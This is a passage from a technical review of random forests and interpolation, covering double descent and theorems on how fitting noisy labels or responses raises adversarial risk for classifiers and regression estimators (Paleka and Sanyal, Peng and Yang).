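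Mentch and Zhou argue that choosing split features at random acts as a form of regularisation. They prove a version of this for linear regression. Suppose many least-squares fits each use a random m of the p features, and the features are orthogonal. A feature's coefficient takes its full value in the fits that include it and zero in the rest, so averaging multiplies every coefficient by m/p. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, shrinks them by the same amount when its penalty is (p − m)/m. In a forest, the shrinkage is less uniform because important features are chosen for more of the splits where they are available.

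If this is right, random features should help most when the noise is strong. Mentch and Zhou compared forests that consider a third of the features at each split with bagging, which uses the bootstrap but considers all features. They simulated four settings at signal-to-noise ratios (the variance of f*(X) divided by the noise variance σ²) from 0.05 to 6, with 500 repetitions each. In every setting the forest's advantage shrank as the ratio rose, and bagging eventually did better. They also added noise to the responses in 15 real datasets, and the forest improved relative to bagging as the noise increased, apart from small temporary dips in two of them.

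Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, repeated one of these simulations and separated the bias from the variance. The training sets had 200 points and five features, the forest considered one feature at each split, and the regression function, scaled to have variance 1, included a curve and an interaction. Squared bias and variance add up to the standard risk:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bagging (squared bias + variance) | Random forest (squared bias + variance) |
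|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 + 2.41 = 2.46 | 0.12 + 1.39 = 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.06 + 0.17 = 0.23 | 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13 | 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19 |

Restricting the features more than doubles the squared bias and nearly halves the variance at every noise level. This lowers the risk when noise is strong, because variance is then nearly all of the risk, but raises it when noise is weak. The usual explanation of forests, that random features make the trees less alike, would not have predicted this pattern. The correlation between trees fell from 0.12 to 0.07 when noise was strongest and from 0.14 to 0.05 when it was weakest, so it fell more where restricting the features raised the risk.

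The signal-to-noise ratio alone does not determine whether the forest or bagging predicts better. One function in the study has a narrow jump along one of its two features. At a ratio of 6, bagging's mean squared error against noisy responses was 37% higher than the forest's on this function, because trees rarely split on the feature with the jump unless random feature selection excludes the other, and bagging does not use random feature selection. At a ratio of 1, Revelas and colleagues found that correlated features favour the forest and many irrelevant features favour bagging.

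Both studies show when random features help. But their regression forests use the bootstrap and stop splitting at about five points, so the studies cannot show whether fitting every response helps or hurts.

### Smoothing at training inputs and at new ones

In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) tested this more directly. They averaged the sum of squared weights, Σ W_i(x)², over a set of inputs and took the reciprocal to get an effective number of neighbours. This number is k for a rule that averages k neighbours equally. The sum of squared weights also governs the noise variance of the median forest.

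Curth and colleagues trained forests without the bootstrap on 500 simulated points with five features. At training inputs, fully grown forests scored 1, as any interpolating forest must. At new inputs, the score rose as they added trees and as they allowed fewer features at each split. The gap between the two scores measures the spiked-smooth shape. With 50 trees, smoothing more by making the choice of features more random first lowered the test error and then raised it, much as increasing k does for a nearest-neighbour rule.

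They then limited the trees to 100 or 200 leaves, so that the forests no longer fitted every response. These forests had very different training errors from the fully grown forest with 500 leaves, but virtually the same test errors. The shallower forests and bootstrapped forests also smoothed more at new inputs than at training inputs, though the gap was smaller for the shallower forests. This counts against the claim that forests work because they interpolate. Forests need varied trees, whose averages smooth the prediction between training points, and deep trees can provide that variety whether or not they fit every response.

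Curth and colleagues therefore treat the spiked-smooth account as a special case of Mentch and Zhou's, since the smoothing comes from the randomness in the trees. They disagree with Mentch and Zhou about whether forests help only by reducing variance. In simulations with noiseless responses, fully grown forests still predicted better on new inputs than single trees. Unlike a single fully grown tree, an average of trees can take values between the training responses. When Curth and colleagues trained 50 versions of each model on the same data, even the best single tree had a larger error than the best forest with random features.

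An experiment by Arnould and colleagues follows interpolating regression forests as the sample grows. They trained two kinds of forest, each with 2,000 fully grown trees:

- one with the bootstrap and a single random feature at each split;
- one without the bootstrap, choosing among a third of the features at each split.

Averaged over ten runs, the standard risk fell towards zero for both forests and every regression function tested. Only the forest without the bootstrap fitted all the responses, so the risk fell with or without interpolation. Because the forests also differ in a second setting, the gap between their risk curves does not measure the effect of the bootstrap alone.

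### The dispute over double descent

Another argument for interpolation came from a 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and others on double descent, in which test error rises as a model approaches an exact fit to its training data and falls again as the model grows further. The paper reported such a curve for forests, which would suggest that forests improve by going beyond interpolation.

The horizontal axis of that curve combines two changes. The trees gain leaves until they interpolate, and since they can gain no more after that, the experiment adds trees. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) calls the resulting double descent an artefact, because adding trees increases the averaging without making the fitted function more complex. Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, likewise argue that complexity should be measured by the average number of decision nodes per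 tree, not the total, and they find a single descent.

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar reproduced the original double descent curve, then varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. The error followed a U or an L as a fixed number of trees gained leaves, and it did not rise when they added trees with tree size fixed. The second descent appears only when the two curves are joined end to end.

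*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) used the joined axis again, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The forest's test loss peaked sharply near interpolation and dropped once more trees were added, and the peak was higher when all the training labels were random. These results fit the explanation from averaging, because the loss was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A single fully grown tree is confident about every prediction, and averaging the votes of many trees makes some of those predictions less confident.

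So the second descent is evidence for averaging but not for exact fitting. The curves leave one disagreement, about depth. *To Bag is to Prune* reports that error keeps falling as trees deepen, while a U-shaped curve would mean that the deepest trees are too deep.

### Full depth at different noise levels

Which curve appears depends at least partly on the noise. Suppose the regression function is constant, so there is no signal. If the cuts ignore the responses, any weighted average of the responses is unbiased, and the risk is σ² Σ W_i(x)², averaged over new inputs. The risk is lowest when every training point has the same weight, as in a tree with a single leaf. Deeper trees concentrate the weight on fewer points and can only raise the risk. The simulation on the unit square is the classification version of this case. A heavily pruned tree would predict +1 everywhere and make no errors,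 while the deep forest misclassified 6% of the square.

Deep forests can also predict worse than the mean training response when the signal is weak but present. In the table above, the deep forest has a risk of 1.51 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, while predicting the mean would have a risk of only about 1.1. For the other two functions that Revelas and colleagues tested at this ratio, the forest's risk was about 1.8 and 3.0, and the mean's would be 1.2 and 1.0. The trees in these forests were not even fully grown. *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* (Zhou and Mentch, 2021), which treats tree depth as another form of regularisation, similarly finds that shallow trees have the advantage when the signal-to-noise ratio is low.

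At a ratio of 1, the forest in the table has a risk of 0.23, far below the 1.0 from predicting the mean, so deep trees are better than no trees. It is less clear whether trees of moderate depth would do better still. Duroux and Scornet (2016), in *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests*, compared standard forests of 500 trees with forests whose trees had a limited number of leaves. With a well-chosen limit, the pruned forests did about as well as the standard ones. A limit of 0.3n leaves, where n is the sample size, matched the standard forest on one simulated model and performed best on another. Growing trees to near their maximum depth was therefore unnecessary in these simulations, and at worst slightly harmful.

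When the signal is strong, full depth appears harmless. The forests with 100, 200 and 500 leaves that had the same test error were trained on data with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6.3, calculated from the formula for the regression function. Mentch and Zhou note that ratios of 5 or 6 are extremely rare in real data. The experiment is good evidence that interpolation can be harmless, but with less noise than most users of forests will face.

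### Errors close to the training points

All these error rates are averages over random inputs, so narrow spikes hardly affect them. Two of the studies also tested inputs close to training points. Curth and colleagues shifted each feature of every training input by a random amount up to a set limit and tested interpolating forests on the shifted inputs. The effective number of neighbours grew with the size of the shifts. When the responses were noisy, a forest predicted no better than a single tree at the training inputs themselves, but it became better than the tree as the test inputs moved away from them.

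In their data with 20 features, Wyner and colleagues placed a test point at distance 0.1, in a random direction, from each of the 1,000 mislabelled training points. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassified all of these test points. AdaBoost made many more errors on them than on ordinary test points, but these errors kept decreasing as it added trees. They report no such test for the random forest.

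Both studies shift the inputs at random, whereas an adversary would pick the direction that leads into a spike. In the simulation on the unit square, the forest was wrong on only 6% of the area, but nearly half of the square lies within 0.05 of a mislabelled point.

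## Proofs that classifiers fitting wrong labels have adversarial examples

An interpolating classifier predicts the wrong label at every mislabelled training point. If a new input lies within distance r of such a point and has the same correct label, an adversary can move the input to that point and cause a wrong prediction. The share of inputs vulnerable to this attack depends only on where the mislabelled points lie, so a single theorem can cover every interpolating classifier, including random forests and neural networks.

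For classification, let f*(x) be the correct label at x, either 0 or 1. The adversarial risk is the probability that the adversary succeeds:

R_r(f̂, f*) = P[f̂(x') ≠ f*(X) for some x' within r of X].

### Errors close to every input

Belkin and colleagues assume that the inputs have a positive density on a closed and bounded region, and that every input has a nonzero chance of a wrong label. Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any consistent classifier that interpolates. Let A_n be the set of inputs that it misclassifies after training on n points. Because the classifier is consistent, the probability of A_n tends to zero. Yet for any distance, however small, the probability that every input in the region lies within that distance of A_n tends to one as n grows.

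To prove this, Belkin and colleagues cover the region with finitely many balls of radius ε. Each training point has a positive probability of landing in any given ball and having a wrong label. With enough training points, every ball contains a mislabelled point, and the classifier errs at that point. Every input shares a ball with such a point, so it is at most 2ε away from an error.

This half of the argument does not use consistency, so it applies to inconsistent interpolators too. But it gives no formula for the necessary n, which depends on the distribution, the noise and ε.

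Belkin and colleagues note that in regression, an interpolating estimate misses f* by |ξ_i| at the training point X_i, so its largest error over the cube is at least the largest |ξ_i| in the sample. It therefore generally cannot converge to f* in the supremum norm, even if its standard risk tends to zero. The adversarial risk, however, averages over fresh inputs, so it could still converge if r shrinks quickly enough. Peng and Yang work out how quickly r must shrink.

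### Data in tight clusters

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, supply a sample size for clustered data. Suppose that K balls of radius r/2 together contain a share c₁ of the inputs, that each contains at least a share c₂/K, and that all inputs in a ball have the same correct label. Each training label is flipped independently with probability η. Their Theorem 1 states that if

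n ≥ (K / (c₂η)) log(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training data has an adversarial risk of at least c₁. Here δ is a failure probability chosen in advance, not a tolerance for the fit.

In the proof, each training point has probability at least c₂η/K of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. The probability that none of the n points does so is at most exp(−c₂ηn/K), which is at most δ/K for the stated n. By a union bound over the K balls, with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a mislabelled point. Two points in the same ball are at most r apart, so the adversary can move any input in the ball to the mislabelled point, where the classifier predicts the wrong label. The ball contains a single class, so that label is also wrong for the original input.

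Suppose all the data fall in ten equally large clusters and 5% of the labels are wrong. With δ = 0.05, about 1,060 training points are enough to make every input vulnerable to an adversarial attack, however many features there are. The sample then contains about 53 wrong labels, or about five per cluster.

Sanyal and colleagues also construct data on which a classifier is robust only if it does not fit the noise. The inputs lie in short intervals around certain whole numbers, and the correct label depends on whether the sum of certain binary digits of the nearest whole number is odd. A rule of this kind makes one prediction per interval, so it cannot fit stray wrong labels. With enough data, the best-fitting rule of this kind makes no errors on new inputs, even under attack at any radius r below 1/4. A classifier built from a union of intervals can fit every label and still have no error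 on ordinary inputs, but its adversarial risk is at least 0.1 given enough data for the chosen radius.

### A bound for any distribution

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, doubt that real data form such clusters, and they prove a theorem that does not need them. Choose any closed and bounded region C, and let μ(C) be the probability that a random input falls in it. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that together cover C. With labels flipped independently at rate η, their Theorem 2 states that if

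n ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training data has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4.

Some of the covering balls may contain too little data to include a mislabelled point. Paleka and Sanyal therefore consider only the more common class in C, which accounts for at least half of μ(C), and discard every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of that class. There are at most N such balls, so together they contain less than half of the class. The remaining balls contain at least half of it, and therefore at least a quarter of μ(C), which is the fraction in the theorem.

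With high probability, at least μ(C)n/4 training points belong to the chosen class and lie in C. The probability that a given remaining ball catches none of them with a wrong label is therefore at most

(1 − η/(2N))^(μ(C)n/4) ≤ exp(−μ(C)ηn/(8N)) ≤ δ/(2N).

As before, summing the failure probabilities over the balls shows that, with high probability, every ball contains a mislabelled point. The proof does not count inputs of the other class, so a ball may contain those too.

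### How many training points this takes

Suppose tabular data has d features spread over the unit cube, and the adversary can change every feature by up to 0.2. In the table, C is the whole cube, 10% of the labels are wrong, and δ = 0.05. A ball of radius 0.1 in the maximum norm is a cube with side 0.2, so N = 5^d. For comparison, the last column gives the sample size at which, on average, a quarter of the inputs lie within 0.2 of a mislabelled point, assuming uniform inputs with one correct label everywhere.

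| Features | Covering number N | Training points required by Theorem 2 | Training points that expose a quarter of uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 14,000 | 22 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 2.9 million | 490 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 15 billion | 83,000 |

The theorem is very conservative, partly because it must hold for every distribution. With two or five features, an ordinary dataset makes many inputs vulnerable long before the theorem applies. But the last column also grows exponentially, nearly tripling with each added feature.

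For images, the required number of training examples is impossibly large. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. At r = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal's rough count is 10^784 training images, but the training runs they want to explain used 50,000. Counting cubes with side 0.2 gives a covering number of 5^784, or about 10^548, which is still far too large.

Real images occupy only a small part of the cube, so a better choice of C might reduce the count. Paleka and Sanyal show how much this can help when some of the data are close together. If a fifth of the inputs lie in one small cube with side r, its covering number is one. With 10% wrong labels, about 1,500 training points guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 0.05 in any number of dimensions.

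Images do not seem to crowd together in this way. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that, in the maximum norm, the closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so small balls contain a single class, as Theorem 1 requires. But *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that the distance between two images in this norm is nearly always close to 1. A ball of radius 0.1 around an image therefore contains almost no other images, and any useful cover needs an enormous number of balls.

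Paleka and Sanyal also ask whether the theorem could explain real results if the images varied in only k directions. At a fixed sample size, the bound would then depend on the noise rate η and the radius r roughly through ηr^k. A deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, reached 80% adversarial error both with 70% wrong labels at radius 0.001 and with 10% wrong labels at radius 0.004. A fourfold increase in radius made up for a sevenfold reduction in noise, so 4^k ≈ 7 and k ≈ 1.4. Photographs surely vary in more than two directions, so the covering argument cannot explain these results.

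### An interpolator that stays robust

A sharper proof would not close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal's Proposition 4 gives a case in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and remains robust. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the correct label is 1 if the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, and the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance r < 1/4. The classifier predicts the observed label at each training point and the correct label everywhere else. With 1.01^d training points and any noise rate below one, its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows.

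In high dimensions, two random points on the unit sphere are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they are about 1.4 apart. In 784 dimensions, the probability that a fresh input lies within 1/4 of a given training point is below 10^(−400). Even with 50,000 wrong labels, practically no fresh inputs lie that close to a mislabeled training point. Inputs near the boundary between the classes are also rare, because a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 784.

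For the same reason, almost every input has the label 0, so the example is close to a problem with only one class. The example is therefore artificial, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion about wrong labels. Without further assumptions on the data or the learner, no theorem can guarantee vulnerability when the number of training points grows only polynomially with d.

The classifier in Proposition 4 is built from the correct rule, which a learner does not know. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) gives a similar result for a real training method. It shows that linear classifiers trained on adversarially perturbed inputs can fit noisy labels and still achieve near-optimal standard and adversarial risk, provided the perturbations are moderate and the data come from a mixture of light-tailed distributions.

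### How the learner's own bias can widen the damage

Real networks are nevertheless vulnerable at ordinary sample sizes, and more so when they fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that memorised noise explains only part of this vulnerability. The learner's inductive bias, its preference for some of the many functions that fit the data, is probably another cause.

Paleka and Sanyal's Theorem 7 isolates this cause in two dimensions. All the data lie on a horizontal line segment, and the correct label is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right. One class of classifiers fits each wrong label at a single point and is correct elsewhere. A second class predicts 1 throughout a T-shaped region around each point wrongly labelled 1. The stem of the T meets the segment only at the mislabelled point, but its wide head lies just above the segment, within the adversary's reach.

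Suppose the segment has length 1, r = 0.001, and one training point well inside the left half has a wrong label. The classifier with the isolated error is vulnerable on 0.2% of the segment. If the head of the T extends 0.1 to each side, the other classifier is vulnerable on 20% of the segment, because the adversary can push any input that lies beneath the head up into it. Both classifiers make the same predictions on the segment itself, so testing on ordinary data cannot distinguish them.

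By Theorem 7, a number of training points proportional to 1/η is enough to give every interpolator with T-shaped regions a constant adversarial risk. The best interpolator of the other kind has a risk proportional to r. Paleka and Sanyal designed the T shapes for this purpose, though a small network they trained on noisy data behaved similarly. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the necessary sample size grows only polynomially with the number of features and neurons. For minimum-norm linear fits, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can increase the adversarial risk even if the true model is robust.

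A forest would have no such T-shaped regions in this example. All training points have the same vertical coordinate, so no tree can cut on it, and moving an input upwards doesn't change the prediction. With other data, a forest's leaves may well extend its errors in directions an adversary can use. How far the errors extend depends on the cuts, which are not part of the theorems in this section.

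### Where the wrong labels fall

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that labels are wrong at random. Paleka and Sanyal compare this with poisoning, in which an attacker places the mislabelled points where they do the most damage. Suppose the attacker may insert ηn such points in a training set of size n, and that these points expose a share P of inputs at radius r. Random errors at rate η expose at least P/2 at radius 2r, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the training set has

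(2n/P) (log(ηn) + log(1/δ))

points. The attacker's points define balls of radius r, and those with enough data contain at least half of the exposed inputs. Given this larger training set, a randomly mislabelled point lands in each of them. It is within 2r of everything else in its ball, which is why the radius has to double.

With n = 1,000, η = 0.1, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 30,000 training points. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that uniform noise is almost as harmful as poisoning. Their conclusion is persuasive for data with few features but less so for data with many, because with ten features, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024.

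Label errors can also do much less harm than uniform noise. In Proposition 6, half of the data lie in a few common intervals and the other half in many rare ones. With uniform errors, every interpolator is vulnerable on a constant share of the inputs. If the same expected number of errors falls only in the rare intervals, some interpolator has an adversarial risk of roughly the number of common intervals divided by the number of rare ones, because each wrong label has few inputs around it. Paleka and Sanyal argue that human labelling mistakes resemble this second case, because people tend to mislabel unusual images.

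### Which forests the theorems cover

If every tree in a classification forest is fully grown on the whole sample, the forest interpolates for the same reason as a regression forest grown this way, so the theorems apply however the trees choose their cuts. The only exception is when the dataset contains identical inputs with different labels, which no classifier can fit. Such inputs can easily occur in tables with rounded or categorical features.

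The bounds count only the mislabelled points themselves. A forest usually misclassifies nearby points too, so an adversary may not need to reach a mislabelled point exactly.

A bootstrapped forest is certain to fit a wrongly labeled point only if more than half of its trees have that point in their samples. Mentch and Zhou show, by a calculation that treats the points as independent, that for a fixed number of trees the probability that this holds for all n points tends to zero as n grows. A bootstrapped forest therefore need not meet the theorems' condition that it fit every label.

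This exemption offers little protection, because the covering argument works if each ball with enough data contains just one fitted wrong label. With 100 trees, so few wrong labels can go unfitted that the bounds should hold with a slightly lower noise rate. With 25 trees, the default for bagging in the R package ipred, about 9% of the wrong labels could go unfitted, leaving most for an adversary to exploit.

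## Proofs of what interpolation costs in regression under attack

In regression, almost every training response contains some error. The damage from fitting the responses exactly therefore depends on how many training points an adversary can reach and how large the errors at those points are. Jingfu Peng and Yuhong Yang calculated this damage in three papers between 2024 and 2026. They first found the lowest adversarial risk that any estimator can guarantee, and then how much higher that risk is for estimators that must fit the training data exactly.

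### The best rate without interpolation

In 2025, Peng and Yang proved that the lowest worst-case adversarial risk over functions with Hölder smoothness β is of order

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The second term is the minimax rate for the standard risk. The first is, up to a constant, the square of the largest amount by which a function in the class can change within distance r. For β above 1, the first term stays at r² because even a very smooth function can have a constant nonzero slope.

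No estimator can avoid the first term, because an estimator makes a single prediction at x' for all the inputs the adversary can move there. One steep spot in f* would hardly affect an average over inputs, so the proof uses functions that vary across much of the cube. An estimate close to such a function must vary by a similar amount over the distance the adversary can move an input, and any other estimate has a large error even without an attack.

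With 1,000 training points and a Lipschitz function of one feature, the second term is 0.01, so r² exceeds it only when r is above 0.1. If we ignore constants, a weaker attack does not slow the best estimator.

A low standard risk is not enough to attain this benchmark rate, because it hardly registers narrow spikes. The estimator that does attain it is a piecewise local polynomial with bandwidth h:

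1. Divide the cube into a grid of cells with sides of about h.
2. For each cell, fit one polynomial by weighted least squares to the training points within h of the cell's centre. If these points barely determine the polynomial, add a small ridge term to stabilise the fit.
3. Use that polynomial for every prediction in the cell.

The bandwidth is proportional to the larger of r and n^(−1/(2β+d)). The second value is the usual choice for the standard risk, so weak attacks require no adjustment. Under a stronger attack, the cells widen with r, so the adversary can choose among only a few polynomials, each of which averages the noise over many points. If the cells were much narrower, the adversary could search many polynomials for the one with the largest error. Widening the cells adds some bias, but no more than the attack term already allows for.

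This choice of h requires knowing both β and r. Peng and Yang also construct a version that selects the bandwidth from the data, but this replaces n with n/log n in the second term. They leave open whether an estimator that uses neither value can avoid this loss.

In an earlier paper (2024), Peng and Yang measured the largest absolute error over the cube instead of the average squared error. They proved that the best rate is again the standard rate plus the largest change in the true function within the adversary's reach. To attain it, they take a good smoother and predict, at each x', the midpoint between the smoother's highest and lowest values over the inputs that the adversary could have moved to x'.

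### What fitting the data adds

In 2026, Peng and Yang asked how well δ-interpolating estimators can do by the same measure. For Gaussian noise, their Theorem 1 shows that the worst-case adversarial risk of any such estimator is at least of order

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + ∫ E max (|ξ_i| − δ)₊² dx.

The maximum is over the training points within r of x and is zero if there are none. The notation (a)₊ means a when a is positive and zero otherwise.

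The first two terms need no new argument, because a δ-interpolating estimator cannot beat the best of all estimators. To obtain the third, Peng and Yang suppose that f* is zero everywhere, which the Hölder class allows for any β and L. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Every response is pure noise, Y_i = ξ_i. The estimate must lie within δ of ξ_i at X_i, so its absolute value there is at least |ξ_i| − δ.
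2. An adversary who starts at x can move to any training point within r. By choosing the one with the largest error, it causes a squared error of at least max (|ξ_i| − δ)₊².
3. Averaging over training samples and inputs gives the integral, multiplied by the lower bound on the density of X.

The worst-case risk is at least the benchmark and at least the integral, so it is at least half their sum, up to constants.

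The true function in this proof is constant, so moving the input does not change the correct answer, and all the damage comes from fitted noise. The proof relies only on how closely the estimator fits the data, so it covers forests, kernel methods and neural networks.

The damage also does not depend on an unusual f*. If f* is Lipschitz with constant L, it changes by at most Lr between x and any training point within distance r, so the same steps work with δ + Lr in place of δ.

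The size of the third term depends on how many training points the adversary can choose from. Under exact interpolation with noise variance σ², the expected squared error is at least σ² with one point in reach, 1.6σ² with two, and 3.8σ² with ten.

### An interpolator that reaches the bound

Theorem 2 shows that a suitable interpolator can match this lower bound, up to constants. Peng and Yang start from a good smoother, such as the piecewise polynomial, and alter it only at the training points. At each X_i, they move the prediction towards the response Y_i until it is within δ.

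These changes leave the standard risk unchanged, because a fresh input drawn from a distribution with a density has zero probability of coinciding with a training point. The adversarial risk rises because the adversary can move a fresh input onto any training point within distance r.

The altered estimate is discontinuous, but Peng and Yang show that it can be made continuous or even smooth by spreading the change over a distance τ around each training point. The effect on the standard risk depends on the volume of the altered regions, which is of order nτ^d. An adversary can reach these regions from a volume of order n(r + τ)^d, which can be far larger. For a Lipschitz function of one feature, both risks keep their best possible rates for an interpolator when τ is of order n^(−5/3), or about 0.00001 with 1,000 points.

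The singular-kernel interpolators described earlier follow the same pattern. Narrowing their spikes can reduce the damage only to the level in Theorem 1, and the remaining damage comes from the training points themselves.

### How closely the estimate fits the noise

The tolerance δ has a strong influence on that cost. Suppose one training point is in reach and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The expected value of (|ξ_i| − δ)₊² is then:

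| Tolerance δ | Expected squared error from fitted noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | σ² |
| 0.5σ | 0.42σ² |
| σ | 0.15σ² |
| 2σ | 0.012σ² |
| 3σ | 0.0004σ² |

Theorems 3 to 5 express this dependence as rates using nr^d. When r is small, nr^d is proportional to the average number of training points within reach.

| Tolerance δ | Strength of the attack | Cost added to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At least a suitable constant times √(log n) | Any | None |
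| Grows no faster than (log n)^t for some t < 1/2 | r at least of order n^(−1/d) | Falls more slowly than any power of n |
| Bounded | nr^d tends to zero | Of order nr^d |
| Bounded | nr^d at least a constant | At least a constant |
| Bounded | nr^d above a constant times log n | Of order log(nr^d) |

The first row is less favorable to interpolation than it may appear. With Gaussian noise, 1,000 points and a Lipschitz function of one feature, the proof requires a tolerance of about 4.8σ to cover every radius. This is larger than the largest error in a typical sample of that size, so the estimate does not have to fit the noise.

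Suppose the tolerance is moderate, with δ = σ(log n)^(1/4), and one training point is in reach. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to a million lowers the expected error that interpolation adds only from 0.033σ² to 0.014σ², while the minimax rate for a Lipschitz function of one feature falls by a factor of 100. One formula in the proof of Theorem 4 has (δ + σ)² where it should have δ² + σ². Correcting it reduces the stated bound by a power of log n, which is too little to change the conclusion.

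With a bounded tolerance, the risk added by interpolation has three regimes as the attack grows. When nr^d is small, the added risk is roughly the probability that any training point is within reach, with each such point adding an error of order σ². When nr^d is at least a constant, a substantial share of inputs have a training point nearby, so the risk cannot tend to zero. A still stronger adversary can pick the largest of many errors. The largest of k independent Gaussian errors has a square of about 2σ² log k, which explains the logarithm in the last row.

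In that last case, the adversarial risk grows without limit. An estimator that always predicts zero would do better, because the functions in the Hölder class are bounded, which keeps the estimator's risk bounded too. However, the logarithm depends on the noise being Gaussian. If every error were either +σ or −σ, the largest squared error would be σ² no matter how many points the attacker could reach, and the added risk would level off at a constant.

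Interpolation also lowers the radius at which an attack starts to worsen the convergence rate. For a Lipschitz function of one feature and n = 1,000 training points, the best smoother keeps its standard rate up to a radius r of about 0.1. An exact interpolator keeps that rate only while nr is at most of order n^(−2/3), which gives a radius of about 0.00001, or 10,000 times smaller. Both estimates leave out constant factors.

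### The radius that brings one training point within reach

We can calculate exactly how far an adversary must be able to move an input to have one training point in reach on average. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the cube and the adversary can change every feature by up to r. Two independent uniform values differ by at most r with probability 1 − (1 − r)². A training point is in reach only if this holds for all d features, so the average number in reach is

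n[1 − (1 − r)²]^d.

Setting this equal to one and solving for r gives

r = 1 − √(1 − n^(−1/d)).

| Features | Radius with 1,000 training points | Radius with a million training points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

An interpolator trained on 1,000 points with one feature is vulnerable to changes of 0.05% of that feature's range. With ten features, the adversary must be able to change every feature by up to 29% of its range.

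### Why more data can hurt an interpolator

At a fixed radius, more data puts more noisy responses within the adversary's reach. The next table gives the lower bound on an exact interpolator's expected squared error under attack when f* is zero, σ is 1 and r is 0.05. The bound ignores the edges of the cube.

| Training points | 1 feature | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.000000001 |
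| 100 | 3.7 | 0.10 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 0.85 | 0.0000001 |

With one feature, an input has about one training point within the attack's reach when n = 10 and about 100 when n = 1,000. The extra data would help a smoother average out noise but gives an interpolator more errors to reproduce. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. In their example, the radius is (n/log n)^(−1/d), and an interpolator's best worst-case risk is of order log log n. If the radius stays fixed while the sample grows from n to n², the risk rises to order log n.

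More data lowers the benchmark's second term and leaves its attack term unchanged, so the benchmark never rises with n. The curse therefore comes from fitting the extra responses closely rather than from having more data.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a related result that does not require the inputs to have a density. With high probability, every function on the unit ball whose average squared training error is below the noise variance by at least ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least order εn^(1/d), where n is the number of training points and d is the number of features. As more points fill a bounded space, some neighbouring inputs have very different noisy responses, and the function must change steeply between them. With 1,000 points, the factor n^(1/d) is 1,000 for one feature, 10 for three and about 2 for ten.

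The condition on the training error is much weaker than δ-interpolation, since it applies to an average and a model can meet it while missing many responses. But the conclusion is also weaker, because a Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which may affect very few inputs. A large constant therefore does not by itself imply a large adversarial risk.

Wu and colleagues suggest that when a dataset is very large relative to its dimension, it may help to discard some of the data or add features to spread the points out. The theory supports this advice for an estimator that has to interpolate. Where interpolation is optional, smoothing is better because it reduces the damage from noise while using all the observations.

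### What higher dimension changes

More features reduce the effect of interpolation because the training points lie farther apart. In the last table, going from one feature to ten reduces this effect at 1,000 points from 7.7 to one ten-millionth. For some function classes, this advantage also appears in the rates. With ten features and β = 2, an interpolator matches the benchmark up to a radius of order n^(−1/8), because within that range the nr^d term is no larger than the benchmark.

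But the benchmark gets much worse with more features. For Lipschitz functions and 1,000 points, the minimax rate n^(−2/(2+d)) is 0.01 with one feature and 0.32 with ten. Adding features therefore reduces the extra error from interpolation without making estimation easier.

The benefit also depends on the inputs filling the cube, which the bounded-density assumption guarantees. If a dataset's ten features are all copies of one uniform variable, the maximum-norm distance between two inputs is the same as with a single feature. An adversary then has one of 1,000 training points in reach at a radius of 0.0005 instead of 0.29. Real features are seldom exact copies, but strong correlations or clusters have a similar effect, so an interpolator can be less robust than its number of features suggests.

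The first two steps of the proof of Theorem 1 don't use the density. For other input distributions, an interpolator therefore still incurs the largest error within the attacker's reach, averaged over fresh inputs, and only the step that expresses this average in terms of nr^d fails.

### When the noise is small

The theorems keep the noise variance σ² fixed as n grows. The added error from exact interpolation is proportional to σ², so it may be negligible if the responses are very accurate. For example, at 1,000 points, one feature and r = 0.05, lowering the noise variance from 1 to 0.001 would reduce the added error from 7.7 to 0.0077. Without noise, the third term in Theorem 1 vanishes, and the altered smoother attains the benchmark while fitting every response.

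Even on noiseless data, the choice of interpolator can reduce robustness. Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues prove that adding a ridge penalty can improve robustness in this setting for linear models with many features.

### Wide networks and early stopping

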